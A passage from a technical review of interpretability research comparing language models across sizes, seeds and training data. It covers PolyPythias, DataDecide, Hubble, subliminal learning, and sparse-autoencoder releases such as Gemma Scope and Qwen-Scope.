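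The team also trained small classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal states. Over the course of training, the classifiers' scores correlated between model sizes at 0.99 on average. Any two sets of learning curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly, so this figure is less impressive than it looks.

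Individual answers were less stable than average scores, since two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On multiple-choice questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

### The two bad runs

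Two of the fifty runs went wrong, both at 410M (seeds 3 and 4). They were the only runs whose final accuracy, on four tasks where every model beat chance, was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss.

A second method used only the weights. The team computed statistics for every checkpoint, such as the average size of the weights and how much they varied. It then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts the checkpoints into a few states and describes how a run moves between them. Normal runs passed through five states in order. The two bad runs entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to earlier states. They departed from the normal sequence long before their accuracy dropped.

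State models fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M runs also identified the two bad 410M runs, with an R² above 0.9 for final performance. This is a rare case of using small models to predict something about a larger model's internals. But there are only ten 410M runs, and the two failures account for much of the variation, so the result mainly shows that the method can identify a failed run. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computation.

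Two of the ten 410M runs failed in this way, but none of the 40 smaller runs did. If failure is that common at larger sizes, a suite with one run per size could easily contain a bad model. Pythia's original 410M model is not an outlier, but its models from 1.0B up can't be checked in the same way because those sizes have no repeated runs.

### Starting weights or data order?

In the 45 main runs, the starting weights and the data order change together. To separate their effects, van der Wal and colleagues also released six 160M models. Three were supposed to differ from the original only in data order, and three only in starting weights.

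The second group's labels are misleading. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared the earliest checkpoints and found that the three "weight-seed" models had new weights at step 0 but the original model's weights at step 1, apparently because something had reset them. These models also used the original data order, so they vary neither factor. The "data-seed" models share the original's starting weights and have different data orders, but not the orders the release describes.

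The check on data order compares the input embedding matrices of two runs after a few training steps. A token's row changes noticeably only after the token has occurred in training, so the unchanged rows show which rare tokens have not yet appeared. If the two runs used the same data order, the same rows should be unchanged in both.

The mistake also showed that a tiny disturbance at the start of training is enough to change a model's final weights substantially. The optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients, and in the weight-seed models this average still contained one gradient from the discarded weights. Apart from that and small numerical differences, the runs should have repeated the original. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with a different data order. This distance doesn't measure how differently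 the models work.

A model retrained to copy an earlier one can still differ from it. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia 160M with the original starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. On their main measure, the copy was only about as closely related to the original as a model with the same starting weights and a different data order. A copy made with a newer version of the software was even less faithful, because its learning rate kept falling until step 143,000. In the version used for PolyPythias, the learning rate reached its minimum at about step 115,000 and then stayed constant. Anyone who adds models to the suite, or works out the learning rate at a late checkpoint, needs to know which schedule applies.

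### When runs agree

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, asked how similar the predictions of repeated runs are at each stage of training. They used five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of text. For every token, they compared the probabilities that two runs gave to all possible next tokens:

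divergence = sum over tokens of (A's probability × log(A's probability ÷ B's probability))

Identical predictions have a divergence of 0. If run A gives "are" 80% and "is" 20%, while run B gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.19 with natural logarithms. The researchers averaged this over all pairs of runs and all positions, and found four phases:

| Steps | Similarity between runs | What the models are learning |
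|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | To use the context, at first in different ways |
| From 2,000 | Slowly rises again in the larger models | To make better use of long contexts |

The loss falls throughout, so for a while the runs improve while becoming less alike. They agree early on because their solution is too simple to allow much variety. That simplicity probably also explains why agreement on multiple-choice answers peaks near step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this peak is an artefact of all the models picking the same wrong answers.

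In the last phase, the larger models converge faster. The smallest hardly converge, and end training about as different from one another as they began. Learning rate may contribute, since Pythia 410M's peak rate is less than a third of the 70M's, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the three smallest sizes share a learning rate and still differ. The selected seeds also include one of the two failed 410M runs, which should make the 410M models look less alike, so the true effect of size may be larger.

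Fehlauer and colleagues note that the last phase starts at about the time induction heads form, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. Their only evidence is the timing, and the learning rate also peaks at around that point. Testing the idea would require preventing or delaying the formation of induction heads in some training runs.

Averages again hide differences between tokens. Runs agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "might", but on rare tokens they finish further apart than they started. If two small models handle a rare name differently, that is therefore weak evidence of anything except chance. Claims about timing also need care, because many of the events researchers have dated in Pythia, including the low point on the indirect-object task, fall between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the runs have just moved apart.

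### What two models can have in common

Suppose repeated runs do contain the same kind of head. In what sense is it the same? The heads within a layer have no natural order, so "layer 3, head 1" in one run need not correspond to "layer 3, head 1" in another. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence that a claim about mechanisms might assert:

| Correspondence | What the claim says about two models |
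|---|---|
| Functional | Both have components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The components appear at the same point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | They connect to other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region or form a similar structure in the space of weights or activations |

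Trott treats the functional kind as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The others are extra evidence, and some can hold without the rest. For example, Tigges and colleagues' claim about the indirect-object circuit is functional, developmental and relational, but not positional, because the heads involved changed even within a single run.

Trott also suggests that a function is likely to recur if it is defined directly on tokens and is clearly useful for predicting the next one. Induction heads meet both conditions. A head that researchers define by a human concept, such as irony, would be less likely to recur.

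The test case was a simple one, 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Such a head can supply the first half of an induction circuit. Trott scored each head by

1-back score = average attention from each token to the token before it

and did this for nine seeds of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M at 16 checkpoints, using ten short English stories. Each model's highest score rose at around step 1,000, whatever the size or seed. A curve based on the training step alone explained 95% of the variation. Position was much less consistent. In the 14M model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and across sizes there was only a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

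Size also had a smaller effect. In larger models, 1-back attention appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Because each size had nine runs, Trott could show that these differences were larger than chance would explain, which Tigges and colleagues could not do for their learning curves. However, Trott used the highest-scoring head in each model, and the best of the 410M model's 384 heads will tend to score higher than the best of the 14M model's 24, even if typical heads are the same. Comparing equal-sized random samples of heads would help to show whether the number of heads explains the differences.

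Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models depend on them. The difference matters because, in Rivière and Trott's work on ambiguous words, disabling the relevant heads clearly impaired the 14M model but hardly affected the 410M model.

Researchers may still need generalization even if automated tools let them search every new model. Trott argues that they would need a way to describe how the results resemble each other. A more practical reason is that outsiders can't search a model whose weights they don't have.

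### Changing the pronouns

Repeated runs show how much a model's properties depend on chance. To find out what causes a property, researchers have to deliberately change something in training. The earliest example in Pythia is the pronoun experiment by Biderman and colleagues.

The altered runs started from checkpoints of four models trained on the deduplicated data (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B), saved 21 billion tokens before the end, with 7% of training left. Each run loaded the saved optimizer state and resumed on the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. A second run of the 1.4B model started 63 billion tokens before the end, with 21% of training left. The original models served as the comparison.

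They measured gender bias in two ways:

- *WinoBias* links pronouns to occupations. In one prompt, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model must choose whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotypical choices, so 50% means no bias.
- *CrowS-Pairs* contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the more stereotyped sentence more probable.

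Stereotypical choices on WinoBias fell in every retrained model. The 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at all four sizes, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased before. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, did not drop much, so the models had not simply become worse at language.

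The pronouns are the only planned difference, so the swap explains the fall in bias. The experiment doesn't show how the models changed. A model that simply came to prefer "her" everywhere would also move towards 50% on WinoBias, if the test has as many male stereotypes as female ones. But it would not fall below 50%, as the 6.9B model did, so that model probably changed in some other way too. Comparing the circuits that link occupations to pronouns before and after the swap could settle the question.

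The apparent size effect is less certain than the effect of the swap. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more because they learn more complex relationships, but they retrained only one model per size. Van der Wal and colleagues later found large differences between seeds on bias tests, which they attribute to the tests' poor reliability. Resuming training from a shared checkpoint removes much of that variation. As a further control, researchers could resume training several times with harmless changes to the text and measure how much the bias scores vary by chance.

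### Many corpora and planted text

Ai2's DataDecide does the same kind of thing on a much larger scale, varying the whole training corpus. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, with three seeds each, making 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. Some of the corpora are closely related. Dolma comes in versions without code, without mathematics and code, and without Reddit posts, while other corpora mix Dolma with a filtered web collection in different proportions. The second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned computation at every size except 1B, where all three runs are complete.

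The team wanted to know whether small models can be used to choose the best corpus for a larger one. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and in about 80% of them the corpus that scored higher with 150M models was also the better one at 1B, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation. Some of the errors are probably near-ties, since even an average over three 1B runs leaves some doubt about which corpus is better.

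A benchmark's predictability depended on how far apart the corpora's scores were and how much repeated runs on one corpus varied. The same applies to internal measurements. For example, researchers can detect an effect of the data on the number of induction heads only if changing the corpus changes that number more than changing the seed does.

Interpretability researchers could make more use of DataDecide. For example, to find out whether a mechanism for matching brackets depends on training on code, they could look for it in models trained on Dolma with and without code, at several sizes. The suite is weaker for comparing sizes, because every model is trained on 100 tokens per parameter and larger models are therefore also trained on more text.

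*Hubble* (2025) presents a suite for studying memorization, in which the developers planted chosen passages in the training text. Its core is eight models that cover every combination of two sizes (1B and 8B), two kinds of data (standard and with planted text) and two amounts of training (100 billion and 500 billion tokens). With this design, researchers can separate the effects and see how they combine. For example:

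extra effect of planting at 8B = (8B planted − 8B standard) − (1B planted − 1B standard)

Each factor also has four matched comparisons. For instance, the effect of the planted text can be measured at each combination of model size and training length. If all four comparisons agree, chance is a less likely explanation, even with only one model for each combination of factor settings. Comparing the two training lengths also tests for dilution, in which a passage is harder to memorize when it makes up a smaller share of the training text.

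Six further 1B models received the planted passages only during certain periods of training. Biderman and colleagues had already tested whether timing affects memorization, without planting anything. They gave Pythia 12B the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorized sequences were spread evenly over training, so their position seemed to matter little. EleutherAI had shuffled the text, which makes this close to a randomized experiment. Planting passages also lets developers choose how often a passage recurs and whether similar passages occur elsewhere, which nobody controls in ordinary text.

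*Hubble* also includes two 1B models with 8 and 32 layers, half and double the usual number. Their widths are adjusted to keep the parameter count about the same, so a difference between them can't be due to total size, whereas a difference between Pythia 410M and 1.0B could be.

### Does a hidden preference need a shared origin?

Tang and colleagues varied starting weights, data order and corpus to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait by training on output unrelated to that trait. In their main experiment, they trained a "teacher" model to complete phrases like "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, such as "dog". The teacher then generated sequences of numbers, and they trained a "student" model on 10,000 of these. They measured how much more probable "dog" became in the student than in a control student trained on numbers from a model without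 the preference.

Earlier work had suggested that the teacher and student must share their starting weights. Researchers can't test this properly with ordinary models, because two models with different starting weights usually differ in many other ways. Tang and colleagues used Pythia 160M, its PolyPythias variants and 1B models from DataDecide. They had to train their own models to test different starting weights with the same data order, because the released ones turned out not to vary the starting weights.

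The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
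| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same DataDecide model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia 160M and DataDecide 1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't account for any of these rows, so the preference can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor data. Neither factor is therefore necessary, but it is harder to tell how much each one helps. Shared starting weights seem to help a lot in Pythia and hardly at all in the DataDecide models. The experiment has thousands of students but only a handful of separately pretrained models, and the results for a pair can depend heavily on which model is the teacher. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after so much training on numbers that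 the students had become worse at ordinary text.

In a second experiment, students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of from its numbers. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. Unexpectedly, Pythia 160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8B but acquired little from any of them.

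With the checkpoints, researchers could test teaching and learning separately. When students learned from probabilities, teachers made from the step-2,000 checkpoint could already pass on the preference to students made from later checkpoints. But students made from the step-2,000 checkpoint acquired almost nothing, even from teachers made from later checkpoints. The ability to acquire the preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Testing only teachers and students from the same checkpoint would not have shown that the two abilities emerged at different times.

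### What an intervention can establish, and why most are small

Observation can show that two things occur together, such as name-mover heads appearing when a model learns the indirect-object task, but it can't rule out that something else causes both. Repeating the training with one thing changed can rule this out, as long as the effect is larger than the variation between random seeds.

An altered training run still shows only the effect of the specific change made. The pronoun experiment shows that text seen late in training can shift a model's bias, but showing that the original bias came from pronoun counts would take a run with altered text from the beginning. Similarly, the subliminal learning results show that a preference can transfer without shared starting weights, but they don't show what carries it in every case.

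Full reruns are expensive, and the cost rises quickly with size. Magnusson and colleagues use the standard estimate

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training a model ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation. A single 10B model trained by DataDecide's recipe would therefore take more computation than all 75 of its 1B runs together. DataDecide used about 820,000 H100 GPU hours in total, and its largest models have 1B parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410M, also because of the computation required. They mention a 2024 project that trained ten 7B models with different seeds, but its checkpoints are not public.

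Altering only the end of a run is the least compute-intensive way to study larger models. Retraining the last 7% of Pythia 6.9B takes about as much computation as training a 480M model from scratch on the same number of tokens. But by then the induction heads have been in place for more than 100,000 steps. Late changes can show how new text modifies an existing mechanism, but to find out what makes the mechanism form, researchers have to alter the text early. If the question concerns the finished model, they also have to complete the rest of the run.

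## Dictionaries of features released for several model sizes

Researchers can also compare finished models without retraining them, by breaking down their activations into features, mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Since 2024, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and a group at Fudan University have released large collections of SAEs, so outsiders can examine features in models of several sizes. Only some of these collections cover the sizes evenly enough for a fair comparison.

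### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer, and computes

f = σ(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

The first equation is the encoder. The matrix E and the bias b give every feature in the dictionary a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant vector c. For a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, the result might be

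x̂ = 5.1 × "Golden Gate" direction + 2.3 × "San Francisco" direction + a few dozen smaller terms + c

In Gemma 2 2B, x has 2,304 numbers, and the smallest released dictionaries have 16,384 features. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained theirs to minimize

loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × number of active features

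A larger λ lowers the average number of active features per token, called L0, and makes the reconstruction less accurate. The features are named only after training, usually by a language model that reads the passages where each feature is most active.

The first SAEs used a simpler σ that only removed negative scores, together with a penalty on the total strength of the features. Newer ones determine which features are active separately from how strong they are. Suppose four features score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A top-k SAE with k = 2 keeps the two highest, 0.9 and 0.7. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. If the thresholds are 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, it keeps 0.9 and 0.3. Top-k always keeps the same number of features, while JumpReLU can keep more on a complicated token than on a simple one.

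He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the dictionaries in *Llama Scope* with top-k, then switched to a threshold that keeps k features on average. With the threshold, a feature no longer drops out just because others are stronger.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the transcoder's features describe what the layer computes. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is linear, which makes circuits much easier to trace. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes transcoders with an extra matrix that models the linear part of the MLP's computation, leaving the features to account for the rest. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of the MLPs in many layers together.

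A crosscoder uses one set of feature strengths to reconstruct several activation vectors at once. For two vectors,

f = σ(E₁·x₁ + E₂·x₂ + b), x̂₁ = D₁·f + c₁, x̂₂ = D₂·f + c₂

The vectors can come from two layers, two checkpoints or two models. Each feature has a separate direction for each one, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present there. If a feature's direction is close to zero at step 500 and long at step 10,000, the feature probably formed between those steps.

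### What the releases cover

| Release | Models | Where the dictionaries apply | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream in every layer of 2B and 9B; residual stream in three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M; only 131K for 27B |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention, MLP, residual stream and transcoders in every layer | 32K and 128K |
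| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | Attention, MLP, residual stream and transcoders in every layer | 16K and 262K in every layer; up to 1M in four layers |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream in every layer | 32K to 128K |

Gemma Scope has dictionaries for all three Gemma 2 sizes, but its uneven coverage limits comparisons between them. The 27B model has dictionaries only for layers 10, 22 and 34. The only width available at all three sizes is 131K, and the 2B model has it only in layer 12. Layer 12 of the 2B, layer 20 of the 9B and layer 22 of the 27B are each exactly halfway through their model, which allows one comparison at equal width and relative depth. The chat dictionaries cover three layers of the 9B model.

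All 256 dictionaries in Llama Scope are for a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. They cover four places in each of 32 layers, with two dictionary widths at each place. Researchers can use them to study how a wider dictionary divides up the same activations, but not how features change as models grow.

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, is the best suited to comparing sizes. Its dictionaries have the same widths and target L0 values for all five models. The four layers with the most dictionaries are at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. For one combination of width and L0 in those layers, McDougall and colleagues also released dictionaries trained with different seeds, so researchers can measure how much a dictionary varies by chance at every model size. The main gap is that cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270M and 1B models.

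The team made the chat dictionaries by continuing to train the base ones on conversations, so each base feature has an obvious counterpart in the chat dictionary. This is convenient, but it also makes the two dictionaries look more alike than if they had been trained independently.

### Mismatches in Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, describes 14 groups of dictionaries, two for each model. Each group has one dictionary per layer.

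| Model | Version | Expansion factor and k of the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | Base | 16× with k = 50; 16× with k = 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B and 9B | Base | 16× with k = 50; 16× with k = 100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Instruct | 16× with k = 50; 16× with k = 100 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (mixtures of experts) | Base | 16× with k = 50; 64× with k = 100 |

Only the 27B model had further training to follow instructions. If a feature for refusing requests appears at 27B but not at 9B, the extra training is at least as likely a cause as the size. Without the 27B model, each generation has only two dense models, too few to show a trend.

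In the mixtures of experts, the wider dictionary also has twice as many active features, so researchers can't tell which change produced a new feature. The narrower dictionaries allow a better comparison because Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 30B-A3B both have a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and a dictionary of 32K features with k = 50. Differences between those dictionaries can't come from their settings, although the larger model also has 20 more layers.

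The Qwen Team also discarded activations with extremely large values, which occurred most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially at the first token of a text. The team didn't give the cutoff, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't reproduce the filter exactly. Filtering by activation size can also remove more data from one model than from another. The two Gemma releases and Llama Scope instead leave out fixed kinds of token, such as the markers for the start and end of a text.

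*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) releases dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The training text for these dictionaries is public, unlike that for Alibaba's and Google's dictionaries.

### Why Google DeepMind released tools it was less keen to study

By the time Gemma Scope 2 came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs. It explained the decision in March 2025, after testing whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear classifiers using raw activations did better than those using SAE features, including on kinds of requests absent from their training data.

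McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about designing new SAE architectures than about tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of a good SAE, and that SAEs miss some features altogether. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simpler methods.

The main argument for releasing the tools anyway is that few academic groups have the resources to train their own. Training the first Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of storage for activations. McDougall and colleagues say that the research others did with the first release encouraged them to make a second.

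The negative result also matters less for comparing model sizes than for detecting harmful requests. A linear classifier needs labelled examples of a concept to find it, and someone who wants to know what a 27B model represents that a 1B model doesn't may not know which concepts to label.

### Matching features between models

Feature 812 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 812 in another, so researchers need a way to match features across dictionaries. For two dictionaries of the same layer, they can compare the angles between decoder directions. This doesn't work directly between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, because their decoder directions have different numbers of components (2,304 and 3,584).

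| Method | How it works across sizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation correlation | Pairs features that are active on the same tokens | Needs a shared tokenizer; the best available partner may still be a poor one |
| Rotation | Rotates one model's activations to resemble another's, then applies a single dictionary | A bad fit looks like a missing feature |
| Joint training | Trains one set of features for all the models | Training itself encourages shared features |

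These methods also need a baseline for chance differences between dictionaries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 70M, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as stable if both other dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. With k = 64, about 64% of the features were stable. The SAEs received the same data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

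If 60% of the features in a 1B model had a close match in a 4B model, the other 40% might reflect only differences between the dictionaries. Comparing each model's dictionary with a second one trained on the same model would show how much of the mismatch is due to the models.

Lim and colleagues also found that they could use six statistics of a single dictionary to predict which features were stable. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its neighbours, with features in crowded regions being more stable. A classifier fitted on Pythia 70M ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 85% of the time in the 160M model and 82% in the 410M. Classifiers fitted directly on those models were at most about one percentage point better. The team kept the expansion factor, k and relative depth the same at each size. This is good evidence that similar properties make features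 stable in all three models, but it doesn't show that the models share the same features.

### Similarities between sizes

The most direct comparison of feature dictionaries across sizes is by Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared Pythia 70M with 160M and Gemma 2 2B with 9B, among other pairs:

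1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one with the most strongly correlated feature in the other.
2. Drop features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens have no keyword in common, and cases where several features share one partner.
3. Compare the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions in the two models.
4. Repeat the comparison with random pairs.

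For the third step, one measure finds linear transformations that align the two sets of directions, then averages the resulting correlations. It gave 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, against 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure tests whether features that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other. It gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. In both families, middle layers matched best.

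Small groups of related features also matched. Between layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M, the first measure gave 0.59 for 228 features about time and 0.83 for 24 about emotions. Shuffled pairs from the same groups scored 0.05 and 0.15. The measure tends to rise with fewer features, so the higher score for emotions doesn't show that emotion features are more similar across the two models than time features are.

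These results apply only to the feature pairs that the filters kept, typically about 20% of the total, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that many features are specific to one SAE. Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat. Beating it shows that the two models arrange some corresponding features in similar ways, but not whether a 2B and a 9B model differ more than two 2B models would.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, reported a much sharper effect of size. They trained a dictionary on Pythia 12B and rotated the activations of the nine smaller models, down to 14M, to resemble the 12B model's. They then counted how many of the dictionary's labelled concepts became active on exam questions. Models below 200M parameters activated fewer than 5% of the concepts, while the 410M model activated about 95%. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that models need a certain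 capacity to store these concepts.

The method can't distinguish that explanation from a poor fit between the small models and the 12B dictionary. The dictionary allows only one active feature per question. If a small model's rotated representations fall in an unusual part of the space, the same few features may be selected every time, and the rest will count as missing even if the model distinguishes the same subjects in its own way. Training a separate dictionary on the 160M model, with the same settings, would help decide between the two explanations.

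Some studies repeat one measurement at each model size instead of matching features across sizes. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used Gemma Scope 2, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, to measure how many active features two texts share, as a fraction of those active in either. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase averaged 0.39 across the layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne also tested Serbian, which can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, to change the script without changing the words. The overall pattern held at 1B and 12B, with dictionaries of the same width and similar L0.

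Features that respond to meaning across languages therefore seem to be widespread in Gemma 3, though Karne didn't test whether the three sizes have the same ones. The results are also a reason not to match features across models by their labels. In the 27B model, features whose labels describe content failed to respond to Serbian translations up to four times as often as they failed to respond to English rewordings. Features labelled "violence" in two models could respond in quite different sets of languages.

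*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) also uses Gemma Scope 2 for two model sizes to study features that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It compares the 1B and 4B chat models at the same relative depths (about 65% and 85%) and with the same two dictionary widths.

Joint training might let researchers compare all the sizes in a suite at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about 1B parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Its features' strengths also correlated 1.8 times as well across models as those of features trained separately and then paired. The training method itself produces some of this correlation, because it rewards features from one model that can reconstruct another model's activations. The four models are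 about the same size, but each has its own encoder and decoder, so the method could also work for models of different widths.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) designed a crosscoder that better isolates features unique to one model. They used it on models from different developers and found, for example, a feature for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers could apply it to two sizes from one suite to get a list of candidate features that only the larger model has.

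### Features during training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and 6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, within the period when He and colleagues found the greatest change in Pythia's output matrix. At about the same step, most feature directions turned sharply, to almost a right angle from where they had been, and they turned slowly after that.

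The crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as separate SAEs trained on each checkpoint. The team also trained classifiers to detect each feature from a checkpoint's activations. The classifiers made fewer errors where the feature's direction was longer, which supports using that length as a measure of how far the feature has developed.

In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear in Pythia. The heads may start copying well before the model has features this specialised, so studies of heads and features can place what sounds like the same ability at different training steps.

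Sawmya and colleagues applied a dictionary from the finished 12B model to its earlier checkpoints, and found fewer than 3% of the dictionary's concepts active in the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose, fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. These figures may miss some concepts, because directions turn during training and a model could represent a concept early on in a direction that the final dictionary doesn't include. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that crosscoders also had limits on Pythia 1B, with more unused features and slightly worse reconstructions when the checkpoints were further apart in training.

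In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M and matched features one-to-one by activation correlation. They found 51 features in the 160M model and 49 in the 410M that persisted through most of training. By step 1,000, 73% and 59% of these were already present. Removing all the persistent features at once raised the loss by 0.90 in the 160M model and 0.52 in the 410M. Removing a similar number of comparable features that hadn't persisted raised it by 0.57 and 0.14. The difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty only in the 410M model.

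The near-identical counts of 51 and 49 are weak evidence that the number of persistent features doesn't depend on model size. Stecher and colleagues considered only features active on at least 0.5% of tokens, in four layers of each model. They also trained each of their main SAEs on only 256,000 activation vectors, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope, so these SAEs may not have learned many rarer features.

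Ge and colleagues' comparison of model sizes has a different problem, because the dictionaries also differed in size. The features they found filled about 70% of the available dimensions in the 160M model and a smaller share in the 6.9B model. But the crosscoder for the 160M model had 98,304 features, three times as many as the one for the 6.9B model, whose residual stream is more than five times as wide. The researchers think the 6.9B model's smaller dictionary is the likely reason for its lower share.

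## Choosing dictionary width and sparsity when model sizes differ

Suppose a team finds a feature for sarcasm in a dictionary trained on Gemma 3 27B but none in a dictionary trained on Gemma 3 270M. The small model may not represent sarcasm, or its dictionary may have split sarcasm among several narrower features or merged it with something else. If the dictionary split or merged it, a dictionary with other settings would have shown a sarcasm feature. The settings that matter most are width (the number of features) and L0 (the average number of features active per token).

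Researchers sometimes leave these settings unmatched, as Ge and colleagues did with their two crosscoders. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares Pythia 70M with a Mamba model, using 32,768 features for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba. The expansion factor, which is the width divided by the length of the activation vector, is 64 for Pythia and 16 for Mamba. The researchers acknowledge that this difference is a confounder but argue that Mamba's features are grouped in too orderly a way for dictionary size to explain. Training a dictionary with an expansion factor of 16 on Pythia 70M would have tested the argument directly.

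### Splitting and absorption

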